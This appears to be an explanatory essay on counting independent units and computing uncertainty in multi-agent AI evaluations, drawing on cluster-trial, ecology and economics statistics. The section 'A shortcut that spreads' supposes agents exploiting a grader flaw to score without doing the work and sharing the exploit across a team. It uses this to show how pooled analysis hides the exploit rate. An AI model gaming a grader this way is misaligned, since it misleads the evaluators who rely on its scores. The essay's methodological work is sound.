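# Counting Teams, Not Attempts: Independence and Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Evaluations

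## Attempts, agents, teams and the meaning of independence

An AI agent is a language model that runs with a goal, a working context and tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In a multi-agent evaluation, researchers let several agents work side by side and score each one on, for example, whether it fixed the bug, found the answer or broke a rule. The agents can often reach one another through messages, common files or a shared memory. The researchers then average the scores and attach a margin of error, which depends on the sample size. The sample size is easy to state when agents work alone but open to dispute when they talk to one another, and the margin of error can change several-fold depending on which sample size is used.

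Suppose a laboratory runs three teams of 20 agents. Each agent makes one attempt at a programming task, an automatic grader marks it pass or fail, and 30 of the 60 attempts pass. One analyst reports a pass rate of 50% from 60 observations, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. A second analyst notices that the agents in each team read one another's notes, and reports the same 50% from three observations, one per team, with a far wider margin. The 60 attempts are usually equivalent to somewhere between 3 and 60 independent ones, depending on how similar the results are within each team.

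An attempt is one agent's scored try at one task. An agent is one running instance of a model with its own context and tools, so 20 copies of the same model are 20 agents. A team is a set of agents that can influence one another during a run (also called a "swarm", "population" or "group"). A run is one execution of a team from a fresh start. Restarting the same setup after wiping the message log and files creates a new run, and therefore a new team. If Monday's notes are still available on Tuesday, Tuesday is not a fresh start, and the two days count as one team. A condition is one version of the setup being compared, for example with or without messaging.

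Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran copies of one model in groups of eight. The agents in a group talked in pairs for 30 rounds in some conditions and never talked in others. In the main study, each condition had three to eight runs per scenario. A condition with eight runs of a scenario therefore had 64 agents and eight teams for that scenario.

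### What researchers measure, what they treat, and what varies

In the simplest experiments, the unit that researchers measure is also the unit that receives the treatment and the unit that varies independently of the others. In team experiments, these units are not all the same. Suppose a laboratory measures attempts and wants to know whether messaging helps, so it switches messaging on for some teams and off for others. The team receives the treatment, since a messaging channel requires more than one agent. The team is also the unit that varies independently, because chance events inside one team cannot affect another.

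Biologists face the same problem in experiments on cells and animals. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the example of a researcher who suspects that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. He could weigh one male and one female brain five times each, or weigh five male and five female brains once each. Both plans give ten measurements, but only the second tests whether the sexes differ, because weighing one brain repeatedly gives no information about other mice. Treating such repeats as separate units is called pseudoreplication, a long-standing error in the life sciences.

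According to Lazic and colleagues, something counts as a genuine replicate if the experimenter assigns it to a treatment independently of the others, applies the treatment to it independently, and keeps it from influencing the others. They support the second condition with the example of a cage of animals that share one water bottle. If someone puts twice the intended dose in the bottle, every animal gets the same wrong dose, and the errors do not average out. Agents on a team also share many possible sources of error. For example, a test server that slows down halfway through a run can make all 20 agents fail.

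Agent teams break the last condition, no mutual influence, most often, and they can break it even when the first two hold. For example, the laboratory might toss a coin for each agent and give half of every team better instructions, so that assignment and treatment happen agent by agent. But an agent with the better instructions may post its working solution in the team's channel, where an agent with the worse instructions copies it. The agents' outcomes are then not independent, even though the coin tosses were. Statisticians call it interference when one agent's treatment or actions change another agent's outcome.

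### Independence

Two results are independent if, once the long-run pass rate is known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. All 60 agents are copies of one model, so a pass by agent 1 raises the estimated pass rate for the rest. This doesn't make their results dependent, because the pass rate is what the study is estimating. Suppose the long-run pass rate is already known to be 50%, and agent 1 passes. An agent on a different team still has a 50% chance of passing, while a teammate that has read agent 1's solution now has a higher chance.

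The independent unit is the smallest unit whose result gives no information about the chance variation in the others' results, and the number of such units is the sample size for inference. If agents have no messaging, shared files or shared memory, the unit may be the single attempt, provided no common server or other incidental factor links their results. A no-interaction control is a version of the experiment with the same agents, tasks and instructions but no communication.

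Every common measure of uncertainty depends on the sample size. The standard error is the standard deviation of a study's result over imagined repeats of the whole study, which is roughly how far the study's average typically falls from the true long-run average. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of such repeats, and with many independent units it extends about two standard errors either way. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not differ. All three depend on what counts as repeating the study, and repeating the plain case means starting three new teams. Running sixty new attempts inside the old teams, with the old notes still in the files, would be a different exercise, and its results would vary much less.

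### The variance of an average over teams

The cost of dependence follows from a short calculation. Let there be k teams with m attempts each, and write the score of attempt j in team i as

score = μ + tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the long-run average, tᵢ is the luck shared by everyone in team i (for example, an early wrong diagnosis that all 20 adopt), and eᵢⱼ is the luck of the single attempt. The two kinds of luck are independent of each other, and each averages zero. The shared luck has variance B, for between teams, and the individual luck has variance W, for within teams. A randomly chosen attempt has variance B + W.

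Averaging the m attempts of one team shrinks the individual luck, since good and bad breaks cancel, but leaves the shared luck whole, since every member has the same tᵢ. The variance of a team's average is therefore B + W/m, the expression that Kerry and Bland (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, use for medical trials that assign whole practices to a treatment. Averaging over k independent teams divides the whole of it by k:

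variance of the overall average = (B + W/m) / k

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between teams:

ICC = B / (B + W)

At 0, team-mates are no more alike than strangers; at 1, they are identical. Replacing B by ICC × (B + W) and W by (1 − ICC) × (B + W), and collecting terms, gives

variance of the overall average = [(B + W) / (k × m)] × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

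The first bracket is the variance that k × m independent attempts would have. The second is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates that variance. It includes m − 1 because each attempt's result is correlated with those of its m − 1 team-mates. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate of the average.

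For the plain case m is 20 and k is 3. The two right-hand columns assume a pass rate of 50%.

| ICC | Design effect | Effective attempts (of 60) | Standard error, in points | Spread of true team pass rates (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 50 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 31 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 21 | 11.0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 20.9 | 35 |
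| 1 | 20 | 3 | 28.9 | 50 |

An ICC of 0.05 nearly halves the effective sample size, though it sounds negligible. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, calculate the same factor of 1.95 for classes of 20 students. The last column helps readers judge whether an ICC is plausible. At 0.05, one team might have an underlying pass rate of 40% and another 60%, which would surprise few people who have watched agents work from a common plan. At 1, every team passes or fails as a block.

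For pass/fail scores, some statistical models give the ICC on the log-odds scale, but that value does not belong in the formula. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, specify the ICC on the scale of proportions and add that it changes with how common the outcome is. A value measured on a task that half the agents pass may therefore not suit a rare event such as cheating.

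ICCs in medicine are mostly small. Kerry and Bland report 0.0036 for patients' cholesterol within general practices, and 0.019 in a trial of guidelines on when doctors should refer patients for X-rays. They expect higher values where the treatment works through the doctor, since all of a doctor's patients then share the doctor's response to it. Agents that share a plan look more like those patients. For agents that had talked, or could have, Zheng and colleagues estimated ICCs between −0.079 and 0.129. With eight agents to a run, the top of that range gave a design effect of 1.91, so eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones. But they measured changes in answers to a short personality questionnaire, and passes on a programming task could easily cluster more or less than that.

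The negative figure is correct. An estimated share of variance can fall below zero when the true share is near zero and there are few teams, even though the true share cannot be negative. Teammates can also truly be less alike than agents on different teams, as when they compete for a resource that only one of them can hold. The design effect is then below 1, and the attempts provide slightly more information than the same number of independent attempts.

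### Why bigger teams stop helping

A laboratory with three teams might hope to make up for it by putting more agents in each. The formula sets a limit. One team of m attempts has an effective size of

m / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

As m grows, the effective number of attempts per team approaches 1/ICC but never exceeds it. With an ICC of 0.05, the ceiling is 20 per team. Twenty agents give about 10 effective attempts, 100 give about 17, and 1,000 give just under 20. With an ICC of 0.5, the ceiling is 2, and a team of 20 nearly reaches it. By then the agents' individual luck has mostly averaged out, but the luck they share can only be averaged out by adding more teams.

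Medical researchers also face this ceiling. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) describe plans for a trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 teams of midwives available in each arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting it, would have required 385 independent women per arm. At an ICC of 0.07, the upper end of earlier estimates, 20 teams can provide at most as much information as 20/0.07, or about 286, independent women, however many each team recruits. The smallest rise the trial could detect with the same 80% chance was about 12 percentage points.

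Spreading the same number of attempts over more teams works much better. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) gives the example of a study of 128 patients with an ICC of 0.017. Four doctors with 32 patients each yield an effective sample of 84, and 16 doctors with eight each yield 114. The gain is larger when the ICC is larger. At an ICC of 0.5, 60 attempts yield an effective sample of about 6 in three teams of 20 and 40 in thirty teams of two. Small teams may behave differently from large ones, so a laboratory that cares about teams of 20 cannot simply study pairs.

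### A fair average with a false margin

Dependence between attempts does not bias the average. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the parts are correlated, and the shared luck tᵢ has mean zero. Over many repeats of the three-team study, the averages would therefore centre on μ at any ICC. When the ICC is above zero, though, they would vary more than averages of 60 independent attempts. The usual formula for the standard error divides the variance of a single attempt by 60 and takes the square root, which leaves out this extra variation.

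The resulting error can be large. Suppose the analyst of the plain case reports 50%, give or take 13 points, as a 95% confidence interval. Intervals built that way contain the true rate in roughly 84% of repeats if the ICC is 0.05, and in fewer than half if it is 0.5. P-values also come out too small, so ordinary luck in one or two teams is mistaken for an effect of the condition. Large teams increase the error even when the ICC is tiny. At an ICC of 0.01, the correct standard error is 1.04 times the naive one with 10 subjects per group and 3.31 times with 1,000, by the arithmetic in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*.

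Lazic and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a statistics exam where the examiner has left the room. The students copy from one another and their scores become more similar, so an analyst who counts students sees little spread and infers great precision. Copying can also change the average, and no correction to the standard error will remove that effect. If weak students copy right answers from strong ones, the class average goes up. Similarly, 20 agents that pool their notes may pass more often than 20 that work alone. The average over three such teams is then an unbiased estimate for teams that pool notes, but a biased one for agents working alone.

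## The case for counting each team once

On the strictest view, the laboratory with 60 attempts has a sample size of three. People who hold this view use team-level analysis, which reduces each team to one number, such as its pass rate, and compares those numbers between conditions. They do this whatever the ICC, because they choose the unit of analysis based on how the researchers ran the experiment, not on how the scores turned out. Researchers in education, medicine, ecology and economics all adopted this rule, mostly after colleagues had published many results that broke it.

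### Trials that assign whole groups

Everet Lindquist, an educational researcher at the University of Iowa, set out the rule in a 1940 textbook. As Neil Klar and Allan Donner recount in the James Lind Library's *The impact of EF Lindquist's 1940 text Statistical Analysis in Educational Research*, he analysed the test scores of 3,646 pupils in 24 schools, both by pupil and by school. The analysis by pupil overstated the precision of the average fourfold. Lindquist concluded that the sample size depends on the number of intact groups, here 24 schools. He also criticised his colleagues for often testing one teaching method in five schools and another in five others, then pooling all the pupils under each method. Educational researchers were still arguing about the point 40 years later.

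Medical researchers learned this from the statistician Jerome Cornfield, whose three-page paper *Randomization by group* (1978) deals with trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. Until then, according to *I Have Randomized by Clinic; Now What?* (Vaughan, 2017), researchers typically ignored the correlation within groups and analysed individuals, which risked false positives. Cornfield called this "an exercise in self-deception", a phrase that still appears in *Cluster Unit Randomized Trials*, a training chapter from the US National Institutes of Health.

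Hemming and Taljaard explain that Cornfield identified two penalties for assigning by group: extra variance, which the design effect measures, and a loss of degrees of freedom, which they think far fewer people appreciate. The degrees of freedom here are the number of independent results minus the number of averages estimated from them, so six teams split between two conditions leave four. An estimate of spread based on so few results can easily be much too small, and the t-test allows for this by requiring a larger difference. With four degrees of freedom, significance at the 5% level requires a difference of 2.78 standard errors; with 60 independent attempts in each condition, it requires 1.98. An analyst who applies the design effect but keeps the usual cut-off has therefore corrected for only one of the penalties. Murray, Hannan and Baker simulated community trials in *A Monte Carlo study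 of alternative responses to intraclass correlation* and found that correct error rates required both corrections.

Researchers still publish analyses with this mistake. Webster, Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis render interpretations*, criticised a trial of heat-safety education for farmworkers. The trial had six crews of 8 to 17 workers, three in each condition, and the original researchers analysed the workers without allowing for crews. When the critics questioned this, the researchers reran one table with crews in the model, and two of the three effects that were significant in the table's simpler analysis were no longer significant. The critics could not find out whether the rerun also adjusted the degrees of freedom; if it did not, the remaining effect is doubtful too.

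### Pseudoreplication in ecology

Hurlbert (1984) introduced the term pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It describes tests of a treatment's effect where the researcher treated only one unit per condition, or where the supposed replicates were not independent. Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments in 156 papers, most from the late 1970s, and found the error in 48, which is 27% of all the experiments and 48% of the 101 that used statistical tests. The error was rarest where experiments were easiest to run. It affected 10% of the experiments on freshwater plankton and 50% of those on small mammals. Experiments on agent teams are more like those on small mammals, since each new team costs as much as the last.

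Hurlbert described several forms of the error, and each has a counterpart in agent evaluations.

| Form | What the ecologist does | The same mistake with agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Takes many samples from one unit per condition and counts the samples | Compares 20 attempts from one team with messaging and 20 from one team without |
| Temporal | Samples one unit on several dates and counts the dates | Scores one team on ten successive days and counts ten results |
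| Sacrificial | Has several units per condition but pools their samples | Runs three teams per condition and compares 60 attempts with 60 |
| Implicit | Runs no test, but prints error bars based on samples within a unit and reads them as a test | Charts pass rates with error bars based on attempts, and treats a gap between the bars as an effect |

Hurlbert called the third form sacrificial because the analyst has the information needed for a valid test and throws it away. His invented example tests whether foxes change the sex ratio of voles, with two plots in each condition. Males make up 63% and 56% of the voles in one pair of plots, and 60% and 43% in the other. The ecologist finds no significant difference within either pair, pools the voles, and gets 61% against 44%, a significant difference at the 5% level. But the result comes from a single unusual plot that supplied 227 of the 303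 voles. Averaging the plots instead gives 59.5% and 51.5%, a gap smaller than its standard error.

Hurlbert also rejected the preliminary test. Two plots in a field are never identical, so a test that finds no difference only shows that the samples were too small to detect one. For the same reason, taking more samples from the same units makes the simple form worse. In his example, a herbicide has no effect on beetles, and the two halves of a field hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. An ecologist who sprays one half and takes 30 samples from each will report an effect 16% of the time. With 300 samples from each half, the same calculation gives about 86%. If the ecologist instead scatters the treated plots at random over the whole field, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

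Hurlbert gives an example similar to the shared water bottle, in which several aquaria share one filter or heater and a single motor failure affects every tank. He also argued that closely matched units still need replication, quoting the ecologist Robert Whittaker, whose supposedly identical aquaria differed early on and usually drifted further apart as they developed. Teams built from one model with one prompt also start out closely matched, but a chance difference in the first message can send one team towards the right diagnosis and another towards the wrong one, and each later message builds on the earlier ones.

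### The session in experimental economics

Participants in economics experiments influence one another much as agents do. In a typical experiment, volunteers play a game for money over several rounds in a laboratory sitting called a session. Sometimes the experimenter divides the session into matching groups, whose members play only with one another. Many economists then treat the average of each session, or of each matching group, as one observation.

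Frechette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and their earnings depended on their own choice and the group's median choice. The first median differed between sessions, but in all 12 sessions it remained the median in every later round. By the tenth round, every participant in 11 of the sessions was choosing that number. A researcher who wanted to know where such groups settle would learn about 12 cases, however many people took part. Frechette calls this a dynamic session effect because it arises from what happens during the session. A static effect, such as the influence of a particular experimenter, is constant throughout.

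Frechette also warns that averaging does not remove every dependence. If a tall assistant makes people bid higher in auctions and runs several sessions, the averages of those sessions are correlated. Similarly, three agent teams that use the same faulty test server could count as fewer than three independent teams.

Splitting a session into matching groups gives more groups to count, but it can also change the behaviour under study. In one of Frechette's simulations, players chose between two options according to what their past partners had done. In a very large population, everyone ended up on the first option. When 16 players could all be matched with one another, 2% were on the second option in round ten, compared with 17% when the 16 were split into four groups. Dividing 20 agents into smaller teams might also change their behaviour.

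### A shortcut that spreads

A small model shows how much damage pooling can do. Suppose a programming task has a flaw in its grader, and an agent that finds the flaw gets full marks without doing the work. Each agent has a 2% chance of finding it alone, and no agent can score in any other way. If 20 agents cannot communicate, 2% of attempts score on average. If they share every find, one discovery is enough for the whole team. The chance that nobody on the team finds the flaw is

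0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668

so the team scores 20 out of 20 with probability 0.332, and otherwise scores 0.

Sharing raises the average from 2% to 33%, a real effect of communication that a laboratory would want to know about. It also raises the standard deviation of a team's scoring rate from 3 percentage points to 47, and the ICC becomes 1.

Next, suppose the laboratory compares two identical conditions, such as two wordings of an instruction that make no difference to the agents. Each condition has three teams of 20, and the agents within each team share their finds. A condition can produce only four results.

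| Teams that score (of 3) | Attempts that score (of 60) | Probability | Probability that both conditions give this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.444 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.221 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.037 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to about 0.34, which is the chance of a tie. In every other case the conditions differ by at least one whole team, and a test on pooled attempts treats that team as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The least striking case is 20 of 60 against 40 of 60. The pooled rate is 50%, so the usual standard error of the difference is

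√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/60)] ≈ 0.091

The observed difference of 0.333 is 3.65 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. Every result except a tie is therefore significant, so when the conditions are identical, the test still produces a significant result about 66% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Running more teams does not fix the pooled test, because its standard error is too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, at any number of teams. A difference calculated as 1.96 standard errors is actually only 0.44, and with many teams, chance alone produces a larger difference about 66% of the time. By contrast, a t-test on the six team scores finds a difference only when all three teams in one condition succeed and all three in the other fail, which happens in about 2% of comparisons.

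Pooling can also hide a problem. The probability that none of the 60 agents in a condition finds the flaw is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. When that happens, the laboratory sees no exploits in 60 attempts, and the usual calculation puts the long-run rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, although it is actually 33%. An analyst who counts teams sees no exploits in three teams, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63%, a discouragingly wide range that does include the long-run rate.

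The model is an extreme case, because real agents overlook messages, distrust them or fail to apply them. The largest ICC that Zheng and colleagues estimated for groups of eight gave a design effect of 1.91. At that value, a pooled test with many teams would have a false-positive rate of about 16%, which is far below 66% but still about three times the nominal rate. The strict rule protects against both cases, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one applies.

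### Taking the unit from the design

The best argument for counting each team once is that the experiment's setup determines the number of separate histories, so we don't need to estimate a correlation to find it. If 20 agents read and wrote to one log, we know they share a history before we see any scores. NIH's *Parallel Group- or Cluster-Randomized Trials* applies the same reasoning to people: members of a group usually have physical, geographic or social connections, and those connections are reason enough to expect a positive ICC.

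Pooling the attempts unless the scores show clustering is risky with only three teams, because dependence within teams often doesn't show up in so few scores. In the shortcut model the true ICC is 1, yet in a third of conditions all three teams get the same score, usually zero. An analyst who sees no difference between teams could easily conclude that the attempts are independent.

Analysts can't rely on spotting shared accidents either. Hurlbert thought that most chance events affecting an experiment go undetected. He imagined somebody leaving a bottle of formaldehyde open for an afternoon at one end of a laboratory bench, near the control tanks. The experimenter never learns of it and wrongly concludes that the pesticide DDT stimulates photosynthesis in the other tanks. Many similar accidents can happen in an agent team, such as a misleading note that is deleted before the run ends. Counting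 each team once accounts for such accidents without anyone having to identify them, provided that they affect teams independently.

Choosing the unit from the design does not always mean choosing the largest group. *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* objects to routinely treating the session as the unit in economics experiments where participants repeatedly make choices in the same environment. Under that design, the unit is the individual participant or the group that decides together, and calculating standard errors by session can even make them too small and produce false positives. The paper's objection to the session as a universal unit rests on the strict view's own premise that the design should determine the unit. The same premise allows the single attempt to be the unit in the no-interaction control.

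### Does the rule waste data?

The usual complaint is that averaging by team discards most of the data the laboratory paid for. Frechette gives an example with two treatments, four sessions per treatment, 16 participants per session and ten rounds, which makes 1,280 observations but only eight sessions. Averaging by session makes the smallest statistically significant difference more than 15 times as large as it would be with all 1,280 observations. On those figures, the strict rule of averaging by session would be impractical for most researchers.

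However, the factor of 15 depends on Frechette's stated simplification that session averages vary as much as single observations. That is true only when people in the same session behave almost identically, in which case the 1,280 observations never held much more information than the eight averages. If the observations are independent, an average of 160 of them has a standard deviation about 12.6 times smaller than that of a single observation. The smallest significant difference is then only about 25% larger than in the analysis of individuals, entirely because of the lost degrees of freedom. For two conditions of three teams each, the increase is 40%. Counting each team once therefore loses little precision when the attempts are independent. When they are not, most of the apparent loss comes from overestimating how much information the attempts contained.

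The averages also use every attempt. Hurlbert encouraged ecologists to take many samples from each unit because they make the unit's value more precise, though they don't add degrees of freedom for testing the treatment. He recommended one average per unit as the simplest and least error-prone method, and thought more elaborate analyses would be no better at detecting an effect. This is right when teams are the same size and the laboratory assigns whole teams to conditions. Moberg and Kramer (2015), in a history of cluster trials in the James Lind Library, are more favourable to using the individual data, which can increase a trial's power if the analysis allows for clustering. The usual way to do this is with multilevel models, which estimate the variation within and between teams together and are more useful when teams differ in size.

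A stronger objection is that a team average cannot show whether agents that read the log early do better than those that read it late. Frechette makes the same point about the characteristics of individual bidders in an auction. An analyst who counts each team once can recover some of this information by calculating the difference between early and late readers within each team and using that difference as the team's single number. This method becomes awkward with several characteristics at once, or when some teams have very few late readers.

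Averaging is also not always the more cautious choice. Frechette constructs an example with six sessions of two observations each and no real effect, where a test on the session averages finds a difference at the 10% level and a test on the individual observations does not. Under the strict view, false positives occur at the stated rate over many studies, but any single study can still produce one.

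The strict advice for a laboratory that can afford more teams is to run them. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum populated by language-model agents. Each run lasted 30 simulated days and used the same settings with a different random seed. The paper calculates its confidence intervals across the 30 runs and criticises earlier simulations for relying on a single run, which cannot show how much results vary from one run to the next.

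Under the strict view, a laboratory that can run only one team can still do the study, but it can't use the usual significance test. Hurlbert saw nothing wrong with experiments on one lake or one watershed per treatment, since replication at that scale is often impossible. He praised the Canadian experiments that fertilised whole lakes, whose results were convincing with almost no significance testing. In a later reply to critics, he added that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments. A laboratory with a single team of 100 agents can describe what the team did and how the behaviour spread, and can report the pass rate without a margin of error for teams in general.

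## The case for measuring the dependence and modelling it

Many statisticians agree that 60 attempts from three teams are not 60 independent results, but would still analyse all 60 scores. They would estimate how similar teammates' results are and use this to calculate the margin of error. Hopkins argued for this approach in research on school classes in *The Unit of Analysis* (1982). He thought the usual advice to analyse class averages was unnecessary and limited the questions a study could answer. He preferred a model with a separate term for each source of variation, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose a single unit.

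### The random-intercept model

Suppose a laboratory gives some teams a messaging channel and others none. The simplest model of this kind adds the condition to the earlier equation for a score:

scoreᵢⱼ = α + βxᵢ + tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if team i has messaging and 0 if it does not, so α is the long-run average without messaging and β is the effect of messaging. As before, tᵢ is the team's shared luck, with variance B, and eᵢⱼ is the attempt's own luck, with variance W. Statisticians call this a random-intercept model because each team has its own baseline, α + tᵢ, and they treat the teams as a random draw from all those the laboratory might have run. Software estimates α, β, B and W, and the ICC is calculated from B and W.

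For pass/fail scores, analysts usually use a logistic version:

log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = α + βxᵢ + uᵢ

Each attempt by team i passes with probability pᵢ, and uᵢ is the team's deviation on the log-odds scale. The equation has no separate error term for each attempt because pᵢ already accounts for the randomness in whether it passes. If α is 0 and uᵢ has a standard deviation of 1, a team without messaging passes 73% of the time if it is one standard deviation above average and 27% if it is one below.

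The β in this version is the change in a given team's log-odds of passing, not the change in the average pass rate. A β of 0.5 raises a typical team from 50% to 62%. But if uᵢ has a standard deviation of 2, the average over all teams rises only to about 58%, because many teams are close to 0% or 100%, where the same β changes the pass rate less. A laboratory that wants to know the average change has to convert the estimates back to pass rates.

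*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the logistic version for outcomes such as whether an answer is accurate. Its model has one intercept per prompt, because the researchers ran each prompt repeatedly under different settings. In a team study, the model would have one intercept per team instead.

### Why team averages lose nothing when teams are equal

Hopkins recounts that the psychologist Quinn McNemar, reviewing Lindquist's textbook in 1940, suspected an error in a significance test that ignored how much individual pupils varied, but could not find it. There was no error, because the class averages already reflect the variation among pupils.

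A short calculation shows why. Let each condition have k teams of m attempts. Both methods estimate the effect of messaging as the difference between the two conditions' averages. The random-intercept model gives this difference a standard error of

√[2 × (B̂ + Ŵ/m) / k]

where the hats mark estimates. To find B̂, the usual fitting method, restricted maximum likelihood, in effect starts from s², the observed variance of the team averages within conditions. On average s² equals B + W/m, so the method subtracts the part that individual luck explains:

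B̂ = s² − Ŵ/m

Putting this into the standard error cancels Ŵ/m and leaves √(2s²/k), which is the standard error in a t-test on team averages. The degrees of freedom are also the same, 2(k − 1), if the analyst counts them correctly.

Hopkins showed the agreement on real data from a study comparing two teaching methods, with three teachers per method and 25 pupils per teacher. The F statistic in the table compares the variation between methods with the variation expected from chance. With two conditions, it is the square of the t statistic.

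| Analysis | F | Degrees of freedom for error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, ignoring classes | 7.69 | 148 | Yes |
| Class averages | 1.99 | 4 | No |
| Pupils, with a term for the class | 1.99 | 4 | No |

Hopkins's figures imply an ICC of about 0.11, which gives a design effect of 3.7 for classes of 25. That accounts for nearly all of the gap between 7.69 and 1.99. The agreement is exact only when the model is linear, the teams are of equal size, the laboratory assigns the treatment to whole teams, and B̂ is positive. The logistic version usually gives a similar but not identical answer.

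B̂ can be negative when team averages vary less than individual luck alone would predict. This happened with a second outcome in the same teaching study, where the test on class averages gave an F of 40.8. Most software does not allow a negative variance and sets B̂ to zero. This amounts to pooling the pupils' variation, and it reduces F to about 5.2, which is significant with 148 degrees of freedom but not with four. Chance would produce classes this similar only about 3% of the time. Hopkins suggested that the teachers might have planned lessons together, or that someone had balanced the classes by ability. Either would mean that the classes were not independent, which could not have been detected from the class averages alone.

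### What the individual scores add

Teams often differ in size, for example because some agents crash before they finish. Suppose one team has five scored attempts and another has 50. Pooling gives the larger team ten times the weight, and averaging by team gives both the same weight. The random-intercept model weights each team by 1/(B + W/m), where B is the between-team variance, W is the within-team variance and m is the team's number of scored attempts. At an ICC of 0.1, the larger team therefore counts about 2.4 times as much. This is the most precise weighting if team size is unrelated to performance. If agents crash more often on teams that are doing badly, the weights will favour successful teams.

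The model can also include facts about each attempt, such as the difficulty of its task. If one team got harder tasks, adjusting for difficulty keeps the analyst from mistaking that for the team's bad luck or an effect of messaging. An analyst can adjust more roughly by using each team's average difficulty, but with six teams every extra term uses one of only four degrees of freedom.

Individual scores are most useful for questions about what happens inside a team. Suppose the laboratory randomly chooses half the agents on each team to see the shared log from the start, while the rest see it later. Both halves share the same luck tᵢ, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one half's average from the other's. At an ICC of 0.5 and 20 agents per team, the variance of this difference is only about a tenth of the variance of the difference between two whole teams. With many attempts in a few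 teams, the analyst can therefore estimate the effect of early access much more precisely than the effect of messaging. If early access helps some teams more than others, however, the model needs a second team-level term for how much the effect varies, and the precision of the average effect again depends heavily on the number of teams.

Hopkins gives an example with 12 kindergarten teachers, six for each of two methods, who each taught a morning and an afternoon class. He found no significant difference between the methods, whether he analysed class averages or modelled individual pupils' scores with terms for teacher and class (F = 0.64 both times). If he had ignored the teachers, the difference would have been highly significant. Using the pupils' scores, he also found that the gap between morning and afternoon classes was similar for all teachers, which he could not have tested with one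 average per class.

Researchers can also study changes over time in a team-level analysis. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 student teams an AI teammate that either challenged quick agreement or encouraged quiet members. They assigned the roles by team, used the team as the unit in every test, and tracked how the students' responses changed over several weekly sessions.

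An analyst who has all the scores can also summarise a team by something other than its mean. Blair and Higgins (1984), in *Some Comments on "The Unit of Analysis"*, pointed out that both class means and Hopkins's models can miss real effects when scores are far from normally distributed. They showed that trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme scores, can detect more of these effects. This might help with completion times, where one stuck agent can dominate a team's average.

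### Cluster-robust standard errors

The random-intercept model assumes that all pairs of teammates are equally correlated. Agents that exchange many messages may in fact be more alike than agents that exchange few. A cluster-robust standard error avoids this assumption by using only how far each team's total departs from what the overall average predicts. Suppose three teams of 20 have 16, 10 and 4 passes, so the overall pass rate is 50%. The calculation has five steps:

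1. Subtract the overall average from each score. The residual is 0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail.
2. Add up the residuals within each team, which gives 6, 0 and −6.
3. Square each team's sum, which gives 36, 0 and 36.
4. Add the squares over the teams, which gives 72.
5. Divide by the square of the number of attempts, 60² = 3,600, and take the square root. The standard error is 0.141, or 14.1 percentage points.

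The usual formula for independent attempts gives 6.5 points. The difference comes from the third step, where squaring a team's sum multiplies each agent's residual by every teammate's. These products tend to cancel when teammates are independent, leaving roughly the ordinary variance, but they are mostly positive and add up when teammates pass and fail together.

A standard error based on the three team averages would be even larger, at 17.3 points, because its estimate of the variance between teams divides by two rather than three. The basic cluster-robust formula tends to give standard errors that are too small when there are few teams, and it would give zero if all three teams passed at the same rate. Statisticians have developed corrections for small numbers of clusters.

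### How the methods entered AI evaluation

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended cluster-robust standard errors for tests of language models, with questions grouped by their common source. In the reading test DROP, for example, several questions concern the same passage, and the mathematics test MGSM has the same questions in many languages. On results from models made by Anthropic, where Miller worked, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. It made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test.

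Questions about the same passage are related before any model answers them, whereas agents on a team become more alike by communicating. The formula covers both cases if the clusters are independent of one another. But DROP has 588 clusters and MGSM has 250, far more than there are teams in a typical multi-agent study.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, objected that Miller's methods need large samples, which are expensive in agent evaluations because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. They proposed hierarchical Bayesian models instead. These extend the random-intercept model to several nested levels, such as attempts within tasks within subject areas. The analyst also specifies a prior distribution, which represents how plausible different parameter values are before the data are taken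 into account.

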